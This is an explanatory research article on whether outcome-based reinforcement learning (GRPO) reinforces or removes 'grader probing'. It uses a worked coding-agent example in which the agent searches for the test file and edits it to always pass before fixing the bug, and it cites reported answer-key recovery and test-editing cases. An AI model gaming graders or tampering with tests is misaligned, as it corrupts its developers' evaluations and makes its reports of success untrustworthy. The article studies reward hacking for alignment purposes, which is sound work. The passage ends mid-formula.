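# Does outcome-based reinforcement learning keep or remove grader probing in successful episodes?

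## What is grader probing, and how does outcome-based training assign credit?

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a language model attempts tasks and receives scores for its attempts. An optimiser then adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. In programming and mathematics, the model usually receives a single score at the end of an attempt, based on whether the tests pass or the final answer matches. That score is used to judge everything the model wrote during the attempt, which can include dozens of commands and many pages of reasoning, some of which may have had nothing to do with the solution. Grader probing is one example, in which the model looks for the tests that will score it, or tries to tamper with them, and then solves the task properly anyway.

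Suppose a coding agent receives a bug report that a date parser rejects 29 February. The agent has a shell and a copy of the repository. Its first command searches the disk for the test file that will decide its score, and finds it. Its second command edits that file, overriding the test function with a version that always reports success. The edit has no effect because the sandbox runs the tests from a protected copy, and the agent sees the same failure. It then opens the parser, finds a wrong leap-year condition, corrects it and stops. The tests pass and the episode scores 1.

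In this example, the tests are the *grader*. In other settings, the grader is another language model or a program that compares answers. The complete attempt, from the prompt to the last message, is a *rollout* (also called an episode or trajectory), and the 1 at its end is the *outcome reward*. The search and the edit are both *grader probes*, which are actions that look for or test the grader or a leaked answer, and that the rewarded solution did not need. The edit is also a *hack attempt*, because the model was trying to get the reward without a working parser. But the episode as a whole is not a *reward hack*, because the reward came from the repaired parser. A reward hack would have required a *loophole*, a flaw in the environment that let the edited test count.

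Failed attempts of this sort do occur. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites an Anthropic analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web-search questions. The analysis documented two successful and sixteen failed attempts to recover the answer keys, all during testing rather than training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites less direct evidence from training. According to Anthropic's documentation of Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor reading the model's internal activations detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled reinforcement-learning episodes. This doesn't establish probing, since a model can be aware of its grader without looking for it.

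### Three kinds of look at the grader

Looking at the grader is sometimes useful and legitimate. When a task comes with visible tests, reading them is ordinary engineering because they show what the code should do. In *FrogNano*, a report on a small coding agent from Microsoft Research, Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026) instruct their hack-detecting judge not to flag an agent for reading visible test files. They also found that, among attempts at the same tasks, those that passed were 5.3 percentage points more likely than those that failed to have run a test, and 8.1 points more likely to have run one after the final edit. This association may not be causal, but it gives no reason to want an agent that avoids tests.

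Other probes are neutral, meaning they don't change the chance of reward. For example, an agent might list a grading directory, find it empty and go back to work. In an exploit-seeking probe, the agent tries to get the reward without doing the work, by finding the answer or changing the test. A probe can be both, because "neutral" describes its effect and "exploit-seeking" describes its aim. The override in the date-parser episode was exploit-seeking, but it was also close to neutral because of the protected copy. It used a few tokens but didn't affect whether the tests would pass.

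The text of a command often doesn't settle which of these it is. Git, the version-control tool, is the clearest case. The repositories in the evaluation by Kim and colleagues contained commits from before and after the bug report. An agent that runs `git show` on an old commit to see when a bug appeared is debugging, but one that runs it on a later commit may be copying the official fix. Their judge tells the two apart mainly by the date of the commit. Searches of the test directory are also ambiguous. An agent that searches for a function name learns the project's conventions, whereas one that searches for the issue number is usually trying to find the hidden test for that issue. That test isn't in the directory yet, so the search always comes back empty and has a neutral effect, even though its aim is exploit-seeking.

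How much this matters for counting shows in their figures. Simple rules flagged 546 of 2,499 trajectories as suspicious, and 31 of those held up as hacking on review. (A caption in the same report puts hack attempts at 3.07% of trajectories, which is more than 31 in 2,499 would give.)

Researchers also disagree about what to call an episode like the date-parser one. Kim and colleagues judge separately whether a hack was *present* and whether it was *effective*, meaning it could plausibly have changed the score. The override would count as present and ineffective. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, judges only the act. Reading the test files is allowed and editing them is reward hacking, regardless of the quality of the submitted solution. Under that rule the date-parser episode is a hack. A judge prompt in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N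 Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) is more lenient towards failed attempts to fetch an answer. Because a blocked request is not itself an answer, the judge must check whether the agent went on to derive the solution.

The choice of rule can greatly change the reported number. Gomez recorded 95 episodes in which a model edited the test files. An independent check found the submitted solution correct in 70 of them, and an edited test passed a wrong answer in only 10. The setting was unusual because the problems had defective checkers that could reject valid solutions, and two Gemini models produced 85 of the 95 edits. Still, the results are direct evidence that tampering and a correct solution can occur in the same episode. Interpreting a rise or fall in "reward hacking" during training therefore requires knowing whether the count includes attempts that earned no reward.

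### From one score to an update on every token

The training update uses only the tokens the model produced and the score, so it does not account for aim or legitimacy, which matter to a person auditing the transcript.

In the language of reinforcement learning the model is a *policy*, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its parameters. At each point $t$ it takes the text so far, the state $s_t$, and assigns a probability to every possible next token; the token it picks is the action $a_t$. Training tries to raise $J(\theta)$, the average reward over rollouts $\tau$ that the model samples. The obstacle is that nobody can differentiate "the tests passed" with respect to the parameters. Feng, in *Training LLMs using RL*, explains the standard way round this, which is to differentiate the log-probability of what the model did and use the reward as a weight:

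$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\left[R(\tau)\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\right]$$

For each token the model wrote, the formula takes the small change in the parameters that would have made that token more likely in that context. It adds these changes up over the rollout, multiplies the sum by the rollout's reward $R(\tau)$, and averages over many rollouts. The shell's replies to the agent's commands drop out of the gradient because their probabilities, given the commands, do not depend on $\theta$. The reward has no index $t$ because it is a single number for the whole rollout, so the same reward multiplies the terms for the test-file search and the terms for the leap-year fix.

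Raw rewards make poor weights, because tasks differ in difficulty. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a reward of 0.6, which may be excellent on a hard theorem and poor on easy arithmetic. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, deals with this by sampling a *group* of $G$ rollouts from the same prompt and scoring each one against the others. The result is the *advantage*, which Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*, write in its standard form:

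$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)},\qquad A_{i,t}=A_i\ \text{ for every token } t \text{ of rollout } i$$

Suppose the model attempts the date-parser task eight times and passes twice. The group's mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failing one gets −0.58. With six passes out of eight, a pass gets +0.58 and a failure gets −1.73. A success therefore gets a larger advantage on a task the model usually fails. If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so the advantages are zero and the rewards provide no training signal.

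With two passes in eight, the credit inside the episode looks like this:

| What the model wrote | Its part in the episode | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the test file | Grader probe | +1.73 |
| Edit overriding the test function | Grader probe and hack attempt | +1.73 |
| Command that opens the parser | Needed for the fix | +1.73 |
| Corrected leap-year condition | The fix | +1.73 |
| Closing message | Report to the user | +1.73 |

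*InT* (2026) gives the general rule that a positive advantage reinforces every step of a response uniformly, and a negative one discourages every step. Some versions of the advantage formula, including the one in that paper, leave out the division by the standard deviation, which changes the size of the advantage but not its sign.

The training run behind FrogNano applied this rule to real coding tasks. Each update used 32 tasks with eight rollouts apiece, and Kim and colleagues assigned each rollout's group-standardised advantage to every token the model had generated in it. They masked the tool outputs to exclude them from training. In the date-parser episode, the update would therefore include the override command but not the message showing that it had failed. That message would still be in the model's context when it wrote the next command. The run had five rounds of 200 updates, so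 even a small effect per update could accumulate.

GRPO simplifies an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). It keeps PPO's clipping rule, which limits how much an update can gain by moving a token's probability far from its old value. PPO also trains a second network, the *critic*, to predict the expected reward from the current point of the episode, so its advantages can differ from one token to the next. GRPO has no critic, and whether adding one would distinguish credit for the probe from credit for the fix is a separate question.

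### How common episode-level credit is

Assigning credit to the whole episode is the default that researchers keep trying to improve on. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, Zhang (2026) surveyed 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, published between January 2024 and July 2026, 56 of which propose a method. According to Zhang, most of the surveyed methods set out to fix GRPO's practice of giving every token in a trajectory the same advantage. The survey counts papers, not training runs, so it doesn't measure what share of models learn this way. Later work points in the same direction, including the FrogNano report (September 2026) and *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents* (October 2026), which still treats uniform copying of the advantage as the baseline to correct.

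Zhang considers the practice a crude approximation that works tolerably on short problems and worse on long ones. A model answering a school-level arithmetic question may write a few hundred tokens in a single turn. Agents that fix software take from 20 to more than 100 turns, and in one set-up Zhang cites they averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. An episode that long can easily include unnecessary turns spent on the test files, and the final score doesn't show which turns those were.

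### Does the probe become a habit?

A single update from the successful date-parser rollout makes the model slightly more likely to start work on its next bug report by looking for the test file. Training repeats such updates hundreds or thousands of times, and people who work with these algorithms give opposite accounts of the result.

One account is that outcome-based training reinforces the probe along with everything else in a successful episode. In a 2025 interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, said that a model may go down several wrong alleys before it reaches the right answer. Once it gets there, "every single token gets upweighted", including those in the wrong alleys. He was talking about mathematics problems, but a failed override is a wrong alley in the same sense. He was not persuaded by the usual reply that the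 method merely has high variance. He considers the signal noise and called reinforcement learning "terrible".

The other account also considers the rest of the rollouts in the group. Some of the six failed attempts at the date parser may also have opened with a search for the test file, and training on those rollouts makes the search less likely. Feng describes the basic policy-gradient estimator as unbiased, though its variance can be enormous; errors from variance average out over enough samples. On this view, whether training reinforces an action depends on the outcomes of all the rollouts in which it appears, including failures. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) analyzes this effect for tool calls in general. In a group with both passes and failures and rewards of 0 or 1, the total credit on tool-call tokens turns negative when the failed trajectories contain more of those tokens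 per turn than the successful ones, even though every tool call in a successful trajectory received positive credit.

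## Is a useless probe reinforced because the episode succeeded?

Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) is a well-known source for the idea that reward strengthens whatever came before it, though its main thesis is that reinforcement learning does not generally produce agents that want reward. Turner describes reward as a signal that changes the network and, over many updates, "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". If a trainer rewards an agent whenever it puts rubbish in a bin, the agent gets better at recognising rubbish and picking it up, because those computations were running when the reward arrived. By the same reasoning, the reward should also strengthen a search for the grader that was running at the time.

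Whether a useless probe is reinforced depends on how the algorithm assigns credit. In Turner's opening example, a person eats pizza, and their brain works out which thoughts were responsible for the reward and strengthens those. Outcome-based training of language models has no such step, so it can only separate useful actions from useless ones by comparing rollouts. Turner originally claimed that reward in policy-gradient methods reinforces the computations that preceded it, but wrote in a November 2022 correction that this isn't true in general. The revised essay instead describes reward as upweighting certain kinds of actions in certain kinds of situations.

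*Rethinking Reward Miscalibration of GRPO in Agentic RL* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes "reward miscalibration" as the prevailing explanation for agents that keep repeating unproductive actions after GRPO training. According to this explanation, a flawed middle step that happens to occur in a winning trajectory receives positive credit and becomes more common. Many methods that score individual steps start from this diagnosis. Liu and colleagues think it is wrong, because flawed actions also occur in failed trajectories, often more frequently.

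The same reply applies to Karpathy's complaint about wrong alleys. In his example from the interview with Patel, three of a hundred attempts at a mathematics problem reach the right answer, and he focuses on what happens to the tokens in those three. Under GRPO, each of the three would get an advantage of about +5.69, and each of the 97 failures about −0.18. A wrong alley that appears in one of the successes and about a third of the failures would therefore get a total advantage close to zero.

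### The expected update for one decision

The general result needs only one yes/no decision. At some point in a task, the model probes with probability $q$, the probing rate, and otherwise continues without probing. Let $s_1$ be the chance that the episode succeeds if the model probes, and $s_0$ the chance if it doesn't. The average reward is then $\mu = q s_1 + (1-q)s_0$.

Suppose a single parameter $z$, the log-odds of probing, controls this decision, so that $q = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The policy gradient multiplies each rollout's advantage by the derivative of the log-probability of what the model did. For a rollout with the probe that derivative is $1-q$, and for a rollout without it the derivative is $-q$. The minus sign matters a great deal here, because it means that a success without the probe pushes the probing rate down. Averaging over both kinds of rollout gives

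$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta z]\;\propto\; q\,(s_1-\mu)(1-q)\;+\;(1-q)(s_0-\mu)(-q)\;=\;q(1-q)(s_1-s_0).$$

The average reward $\mu$ cancels, leaving the difference the probe makes to success, multiplied by a factor that is largest when the model probes half the time. Training makes the probe more common if it helps and rarer if it hurts. A neutral probe has $s_1=s_0$, so its expected update is zero at any probing rate and any level of success.

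The date-parser task shows how the parts cancel. Suppose the model looks for the test file in a fifth of its rollouts and passes a quarter of the time whether or not it looks. For simplicity, advantages here are rewards minus the mean reward, not divided by the standard deviation.

| Rollout | Share of rollouts | Advantage | Derivative | Contribution to $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, pass | 0.05 | +0.75 | +0.8 | +0.03 |
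| Probe, fail | 0.15 | −0.25 | +0.8 | −0.03 |
| No probe, pass | 0.20 | +0.75 | −0.2 | −0.03 |
| No probe, fail | 0.60 | −0.25 | −0.2 | +0.03 |

The top row shows the real effect that the "everything gets reinforced" account describes, but the failures with a probe cancel it. The effect would cancel even with raw rewards of 1 and 0, where failures contribute nothing. Passes with a probe would then contribute +0.04 and passes without one −0.04, because making one option more likely makes the other less likely.

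This is a special case of a standard fact about policy gradients. The probabilities of the possible next actions add up to one, so the derivatives of their log-probabilities, weighted by those probabilities, add up to zero. A reward that doesn't depend on which action is chosen therefore adds nothing to the expected update. *Extra Material*, from OpenAI's course on reinforcement learning, uses this kind of reasoning to prove that rewards received before an action add nothing to its expected update, so practitioners can delete them and get a less noisy estimate. But Jang (2026) points out in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata* that when the only reward comes at the end, every token has the same reward still ahead of it, so there is nothing to delete. The outcome reward therefore still adds noise to the neutral probe's update, though its average effect is zero.

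Other work reaches the same conclusion in a different way. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses GRPO with an error-free grader and finds that the average update resembles replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary biology in which types with above-average fitness spread and those with below-average fitness shrink. A neutral probe has exactly average fitness, so it would do neither. *Physics of RL*, a 2026 toy model of how reasoning about reward might emerge, also divides rollouts into those with and without a pattern and gives each group its own expected reward.

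In that toy model, both expected rewards improve during training, but they can improve at different speeds. The same could happen to $s_1$ and $s_0$. Because the expected update depends on their current difference, a probe that is neutral at update 100 may not be neutral at update 500.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO divides each advantage by a standard deviation that approaches $\sigma=\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$ in a large group, so the expected update becomes $q(1-q)(s_1-s_0)/\sigma$. Because $\sigma$ is positive, the division doesn't change the update's sign, and a zero update stays zero.

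Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, derived an equivalent result for a different purpose. They wanted to know whether rewarding only the final answer also improves the reasoning that leads to it. They let $p_c$ be the probability that the reasoning is correct, and let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be the chances of a right answer after correct and incorrect reasoning. In a large group, the expected advantage of a response is

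$$\frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}\ \text{ if its reasoning is correct,}\qquad \frac{-p_c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}\ \text{ if it is not.}$$

Incorrect reasoning therefore gets a negative expected advantage even though some of it reaches the right answer. This depends on the assumption that $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$, which is plausible for reasoning errors but isn't guaranteed for grader probes. If the two are equal, both expressions are zero and the theorem gives no reason to expect the flaw to decline.

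Small groups need a separate argument, because the standard deviation comes from the same handful of rollouts that it rescales. *GradAlign* (2026), a paper on choosing training problems, contains the step that deals with this. Its proof fixes the number of successes in the group, which also fixes the standard deviation. Since the rollouts are independent, the average content of each one then depends only on its own reward. For a neutral probe, the reward carries no information about whether the rollout contained the probe, so the average push is zero for every possible number of successes. Applying the same step to a probe that does make a difference gives

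$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta z]\;\propto\;q(1-q)(s_1-s_0)\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}\right]}{\mu(1-\mu)},$$

where $\hat p$ is the share of the group that passes. The extra factor is positive whenever the task is neither impossible nor certain. For groups of eight it is about 1.86 on a task that the model passes half the time, and 2.33 on one that it passes a tenth of the time. Without the division it would be 7/8 on both.

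A neutral probe doesn't change the probability of a correct answer, $\mu$, so it can't change an objective that depends only on $\mu$. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that GRPO optimises a monotone rescaling of $\mu$, meaning a function that always rises when $\mu$ rises. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the large-group form of this function as $2\arcsin\sqrt{\mu}$. Dr. GRPO, a variant that leaves out the division, optimises $\mu$ itself.

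Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards can matter when a probe is neutral only on average across tasks, because the division makes GRPO give extra weight to very easy and very hard prompts. Suppose a model has one shared tendency to probe, and probing raises success by 2 percentage points on tasks it passes about 5% of the time but lowers it by 2.5 points on equally numerous tasks it passes half the time. If GRPO only subtracted the group mean, the loss would outweigh the gain and probing would decline. After division in large groups, the gain becomes about 0.09 and the loss 0.05, so probing increases. In groups of eight, probing still increases, but the gain is only slightly larger than the loss, at 0.049 against 0.046.

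### Liu and colleagues' lemma

The formula that Liu and colleagues use against reward miscalibration is the same expression in different notation. In their Lemma 3.1, an agent fails with probability $p$ if it avoids a certain mistake and with probability $p+r$ if it makes it, where $r$ is the added risk. The agent makes the mistake with probability $q$, so its average reward is $1-p-qr$. Leaving out the standard deviation, they calculate the expected advantage of the mistake as

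$$q\,\big[(1-p-r)-(1-p-qr)\big]\;=\;qr(q-1).$$

Here $s_1=1-p-r$ and $s_0=1-p$, so $s_1-s_0=-r$ and $q(1-q)(s_1-s_0)$ becomes $-q(1-q)r$, or $qr(q-1)$. The leading $q$ in their version is how often the mistake happens. Dividing by it gives the expected advantage of a rollout that contains the mistake, $-(1-q)r$. Their total equals the expected update to the log-odds because advantages average to zero over all rollouts, which removes the other term.

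If an agent makes the mistake in a fifth of its rollouts and the mistake adds 10 percentage points of risk, the result is −0.016. The negative sign supports their case against the miscalibration account, since training discourages a harmful step on average even though the step sometimes appears in a successful trajectory. But the lemma covers harmful actions. A useless probe has $r=0$, which makes the expression zero, so training neither reinforces the probe nor removes it. The expression is also zero when $q=1$, because a model that always probes never produces a rollout without the probe for comparison. If the probe finds a leaked answer that raises the chance of reward, $r$ is negative and training encourages the probe.

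Liu and colleagues also consider what happens when the model has more than two options. A language model uses the softmax function to turn a list of scores, called logits, into probabilities that add up to one. When one action loses probability, others have to gain it, and a flawed action might be one of them. In Theorem 3.2, they analyse the case of exactly three actions: two flawed ones of different severity, and a third that stands for everything else. They conclude that the milder flaw can become more common for a while as training suppresses the more serious one. But the gap between the milder flaw and the good action can't move in the flaw's favour.

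Suppose an agent probes in 10% of rollouts and passes 37% of those. In another 80% it follows a poor debugging routine and passes 30%, and in the last 10% it follows a good routine and always passes. Rollouts without the probe pass 37.8% of the time on average, so the probe is slightly harmful. In units of the learning rate, the probe's logit falls by 0.0007, the poor routine's falls by 0.0616, and the good routine's rises by 0.0623. The poor routine loses so much probability that the probe becomes more common at first, even though its expected advantage is negative. The good routine grows faster, and as it spreads it raises the average pass rate, which makes the probe's advantage more negative.

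An exactly average probe would get the same temporary lift in this example. The lift depends on the probe replacing a debugging routine. If the agent first decides whether to look for the test file and then chooses a routine either way, looking is a separate yes/no decision, and the zero result applies to it.

### A group of eight

Real updates use small groups, where the effects of chance are visible. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) gives the GRPO advantage for pass/fail rewards as $\sqrt{(1-\hat p)/\hat p}$ for a pass and $-\sqrt{\hat p/(1-\hat p)}$ for a failure. With four passes in a group of eight, the pass rate $\hat p$ is one half and the advantages are +1 and −1.

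Suppose four of the eight rollouts contain a neutral probe. If two of those four pass, the advantages on the probe are +1, +1, −1 and −1, which sum to 0. If three pass by luck, the advantages sum to +2, and the update makes the probe more likely. Only one of the four rollouts without the probe then passes, so their advantages sum to −2, which also makes the probe more likely. Because the probe is neutral, every way of distributing the four passes among the eight rollouts is equally likely, which gives the following chances.

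| Passes among the four probing rollouts | Total advantage on the probe | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 1.4% |
| 1 | −2 | 22.9% |
| 2 | 0 | 51.4% |
| 3 | +2 | 22.9% |
| 4 | +4 | 1.4% |

Nearly a quarter of such groups reinforce the probe by +2, and exactly as many discourage it by −2. In the groups that reinforce it, a useless action gains credit from three successful episodes. Every action in a single successful rollout is reinforced, because each token gets a positive advantage, but the expected change in how often the model uses a neutral probe is zero. Luck can still move the probing rate from one update to the next.

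When all eight rollouts in a group pass, their rewards produce no update, even if all eight contain the probe. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports that implementations typically mask or skip such prompts. So a model that has mastered a task can keep probing in every successful attempt, and that task's rewards will neither strengthen nor weaken the habit.

### Useless steps that became more common anyway

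For the single decision above, the direction of the expected update can be checked by comparing how often the probe appears in passing and failing rollouts. The passing rate minus the failing rate is $q(1-q)(s_1-s_0)/(\mu(1-\mu))$, which has the same sign as the expected update. In *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models*, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026) apply a similar test to unnecessary reasoning after a model has already found the right answer. They say that GRPO doesn't necessarily reinforce every token of this kind, because continuing must be correlated with positive advantage.

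Wei and colleagues found evidence for that condition in a GRPO run on Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open-weight model, with rewards for correct answers and correct formatting. For each rollout, they located the first sentence at which a program could extract and verify the right answer, then counted words associated with checking before and after it. Both counts rose during training. On the same prompts, successful rollouts also repeated their extracted answers more often than failed ones did. They argue that this early imbalance starts a feedback loop in which success reinforces the extra checking along with the reasoning that found the answer.

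This comparison can mislead, though, because it matches rollouts by prompt but not by progress. Suppose the coding agent lists the grading directory only after it has repaired the date parser. Nearly all rollouts that reach this point will pass, so the listing will appear mostly in successful rollouts and will usually carry a positive advantage. But rollouts that reach the same point and stop without listing the directory get the same positive advantage. If the listing doesn't affect the score, training favors neither listing nor stopping. Reinforcement of the probe depends on whether it changes the chance of success from the point where the model makes it, which a correlation across whole rollouts can't establish. The extra checking in successful rollouts might have caught some errors, or those rollouts might have had more chances to repeat an answer.

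The growth during training still needs an explanation. When Liu and colleagues tested a model in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, repeated actions appeared more often in failed trajectories than in successful ones, so their lemma predicts that repetition will decline. But the share of repetitions that the model made consistently, in five out of ten trials, increased with training. Liu and colleagues attribute this increase to gradient coupling, in which updates on similar situations also affect the flawed action.

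## How fast does a slightly costly probe disappear?

Few probes are exactly neutral. In the date-parser episode, the search and the edit used tokens and turns, and the edit could have left a file in a state that broke the later fix. But outcome-based training discourages such drawbacks only when they change the score, and many of the drawbacks of a failed probe usually don't.

| Cost of a failed probe | When it changes the reward |
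|---|---|
| Higher risk of failure, for example from a damaged file | Always, through a lower pass rate |
| Tokens | At a context or length limit, or under a length penalty |
| Turns | At a limit on turns |
| Time | When the episode would otherwise have finished just before a cutoff |
| An error message | When the trainer penalises failed tool calls |

A discount factor, a standard part of reinforcement learning, would penalize every extra step by making a reward worth less the later it arrives. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans et al., 2025) notes that language-model training often omits it. Without it, a pass after 100 turns is worth as much as a pass after 20.

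Penalties for errors apply less uniformly to probes. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026), a report on a model trained to work as a team of agents, describes a penalty of 0.05 per token on any step whose tool call raised an error. A probe that ends in "permission denied" might incur this penalty, but one that lists an empty directory wouldn't.

Length limits can affect the reward and still fail to keep episodes short. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on two large agent models, describes a coding run without the online grader that Xiaomi normally uses to rank passing solutions. In that run, turns and tokens grew rapidly, more rollouts hit the length limit, and improvements in the pass rate became hard to sustain.

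### Drift and noise

Suppose a probe lowers the chance of success by one percentage point ($r=0.01$). The model probes in a tenth of its rollouts ($q=0.1$), half of all rollouts succeed, and each group has 16 rollouts. If advantages aren't divided by the standard deviation, the expected push on the log-odds of probing is $-q(1-q)r=-0.1\times0.9\times0.01=-0.0009$.

In a single group, the noise is about 42 times as large as the drift. Each rollout contributes its advantage times the derivative, which is 0.9 with the probe and −0.1 without it. The standard deviation is about 0.5 for the advantage and 0.3 for the derivative. Because the two are almost independent, their product has a standard deviation of about 0.15, and averaging over 16 rollouts reduces this to 0.0375.

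Over $N$ groups the drift grows in proportion to $N$ and the noise in proportion to $\sqrt N$. They are equal when

$$N=\left(\frac{0.0375}{0.0009}\right)^2=\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{G\,q(1-q)\,r^2}\approx 1{,}700.$$

Even then, there is about a one in six chance that the accumulated push favours the probe. Bringing that chance down to about 2% takes four times as many groups. The number of groups depends heavily on the size of the cost, because $r$ enters as a square:

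| Probing rate | Added risk of failure | Groups until drift equals noise |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 points | 70 |
| 10% | 1 point | 1,700 |
| 10% | 0.1 points | 174,000 |
| 1% | 1 point | 15,800 |

This toy model holds $q$ fixed while the pushes accumulate. It also gives the probe its own parameter, so learning about other behaviour cannot change the probing rate. Finally, it treats every group as a test of the same decision, although real batches contain many different tasks.

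Some details of GRPO change the count only slightly. GRPO includes each rollout's own reward in the group mean, and *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that this shrinks the expected gradient to $(G-1)/G$, here 15/16, of its true value. According to *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), the variance of the advantages shrinks by the same factor. Together, these two effects raise the count to about 1,850. Dividing by the group's standard deviation roughly doubles both the drift and the noise, so the count stays about the same.

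The pass rate matters more. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) finds that the GRPO gradient is largest when half of the rollouts succeed, because reward variance peaks there. This is a reason to train on such tasks, but for a nearly neutral probe, most of the extra gradient is noise. On a task that the model passes a tenth of the time, the effect of a one-point drop in the pass rate caused by probing would match the noise after about 625 groups.

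Whether 1,700 groups is a lot depends on the run. The FrogNano run uses groups of eight, which are noisier, so it would need about 3,500 groups, or about 110 of its 1,000 updates. Xiaomi trained on 1,568 groups of 16 in every step, so a single step is nearly enough. If every task tested the same tendency to probe, the drift would grow to about five times the noise over the 30 steps that Xiaomi charts.

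A large batch makes the direction of the push more certain, but it doesn't make the push larger. With a step size of 1 in log-odds, 30 steps with a push of −0.0009 each would lower the probing rate from 10% to about 9.8%.

### Why removal slows down

As the probing rate falls, so does the push against the probe. If $\eta$ is the learning rate, then each update changes the log-odds by about $-\eta r q$ when $q$ is small. A given change in log-odds also moves a small probability less than a large one, which brings in a second factor of $q$. The probing rate therefore falls by about $\eta r q^2$ per update, and the solution is

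$$q(t)\approx\frac{q_0}{1+\eta\, r\, q_0\, t},$$

where $q_0$ is the starting rate and $t$ counts updates. Each halving takes twice as long as the last. With $\eta=1$, $r=0.01$ and $q_0=0.1$, the rate reaches 5% after 1,000 updates, 2.5% after 3,000 and 1.25% after 7,000. Getting down to 0.1% takes 99,000. These absolute times are only illustrative, because $\eta$ here is a step size in log-odds. The learning rates that engineers set, such as Xiaomi's $3\times10^{-6}$, act on billions of separate weights and can't simply be put into the formula.

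Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) proved in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* that this kind of slowdown is general. For a policy with a separate logit for each action in each situation, the gap between its reward and the best possible reward shrinks in proportion to $1/t$, and this update can't improve on that rate by more than a constant factor. Their proof uses exact gradients, so sampling noise doesn't cause the slowdown.

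Mei and colleagues also proved that an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading probability across actions, makes convergence exponentially fast. But the policy then converges to a different target, in which every action keeps some probability. With two options whose rewards differ by 0.01 and a bonus weighted at 0.01, the model eventually chooses the worse option 27% of the time, so a probe that started at 10% would become more common.

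Sampling adds a further difficulty because most groups contain no example of a rare probe. In groups of 16, about 19% contain no probe at a probing rate of 10%, compared with 85% at 1% and 98% at 0.1%. A group without a probe contributes nothing to the gradient in the toy model, because every rollout has the same derivative and the advantages in a group add up to zero. The few groups that contain a rare probe usually contain just one, and its result is mostly luck.

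In a small experiment, Zhao and colleagues found that removal slowed over time. They trained DistilGPT2, a small language model, to continue the prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. Because the outputs were so short, they could calculate the total probability of a list of bad words instead of estimating it from samples. PPO and RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares each output with the average of the others, cut this probability quickly at first and then not much further. The curve flattened on a logarithmic plot, where exponential decay would be a straight line, which is consistent with the $1/t$ formula. When they trained a second model to find bad outputs and directly lowered the probability of what it found, the total kept falling to a much lower level. The experiment used one prompt and penalised outputs that were clearly bad, so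 it is better evidence for the shape of the curve than for any particular speed.

In a real network, the probability of an action that is never sampled can still change, because the action shares parameters with those that are sampled. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small language models from scratch on text puzzles in which a familiar tool, such as a key, sometimes stops working. After two failures, switching to another tool was the better choice. When the pre-training data showed the switch in 1 of 232 decisions or fewer, none of 90 GRPO runs learned it at the standard budget. Training also reduced the switch's small initial probability by between a quarter and a half. So a rare action can become less likely even when it would have helped, as the model becomes more confident in its usual choice. A rare grader probe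 might disappear in the same way, and faster than the formula predicts.

The effect can also go the other way. In one run of the same study, the model never tried the other tool on one of the puzzle rules, but its probability of switching to that tool on that rule still rose by 93 percentage points, because it had learned the habit on other rules.

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could predict which runs would learn the switch from the expected number of groups in which it won at least once. About 35 such groups gave even odds of learning it. This is far below 1,700, mainly because the switch had a much larger effect. In a puzzle whose rule changes 5% of the time, it raised the chance of winning on the last try from about 34% to 57%. Training can therefore pick up a rare action with a large benefit long before it has removed a common one that does slight harm.

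### Length penalties and time caps

A trainer can make tokens reach the reward by charging for them. Xiaomi does this with a penalty that compares each successful rollout with the other successes on the same task. If the share of the group that passes is above a threshold, the trainer takes a chosen percentile of the successful rollouts' lengths as the reference length $\ell^\star$. A successful rollout of length $\ell_i$ then gets the reward

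$$\widetilde R_i=R_i-X\left[\operatorname{clip}\left(\frac{\ell_i/\ell^\star-1-\delta}{s-\delta},\,0,\,1\right)\right]^{\gamma}.$$

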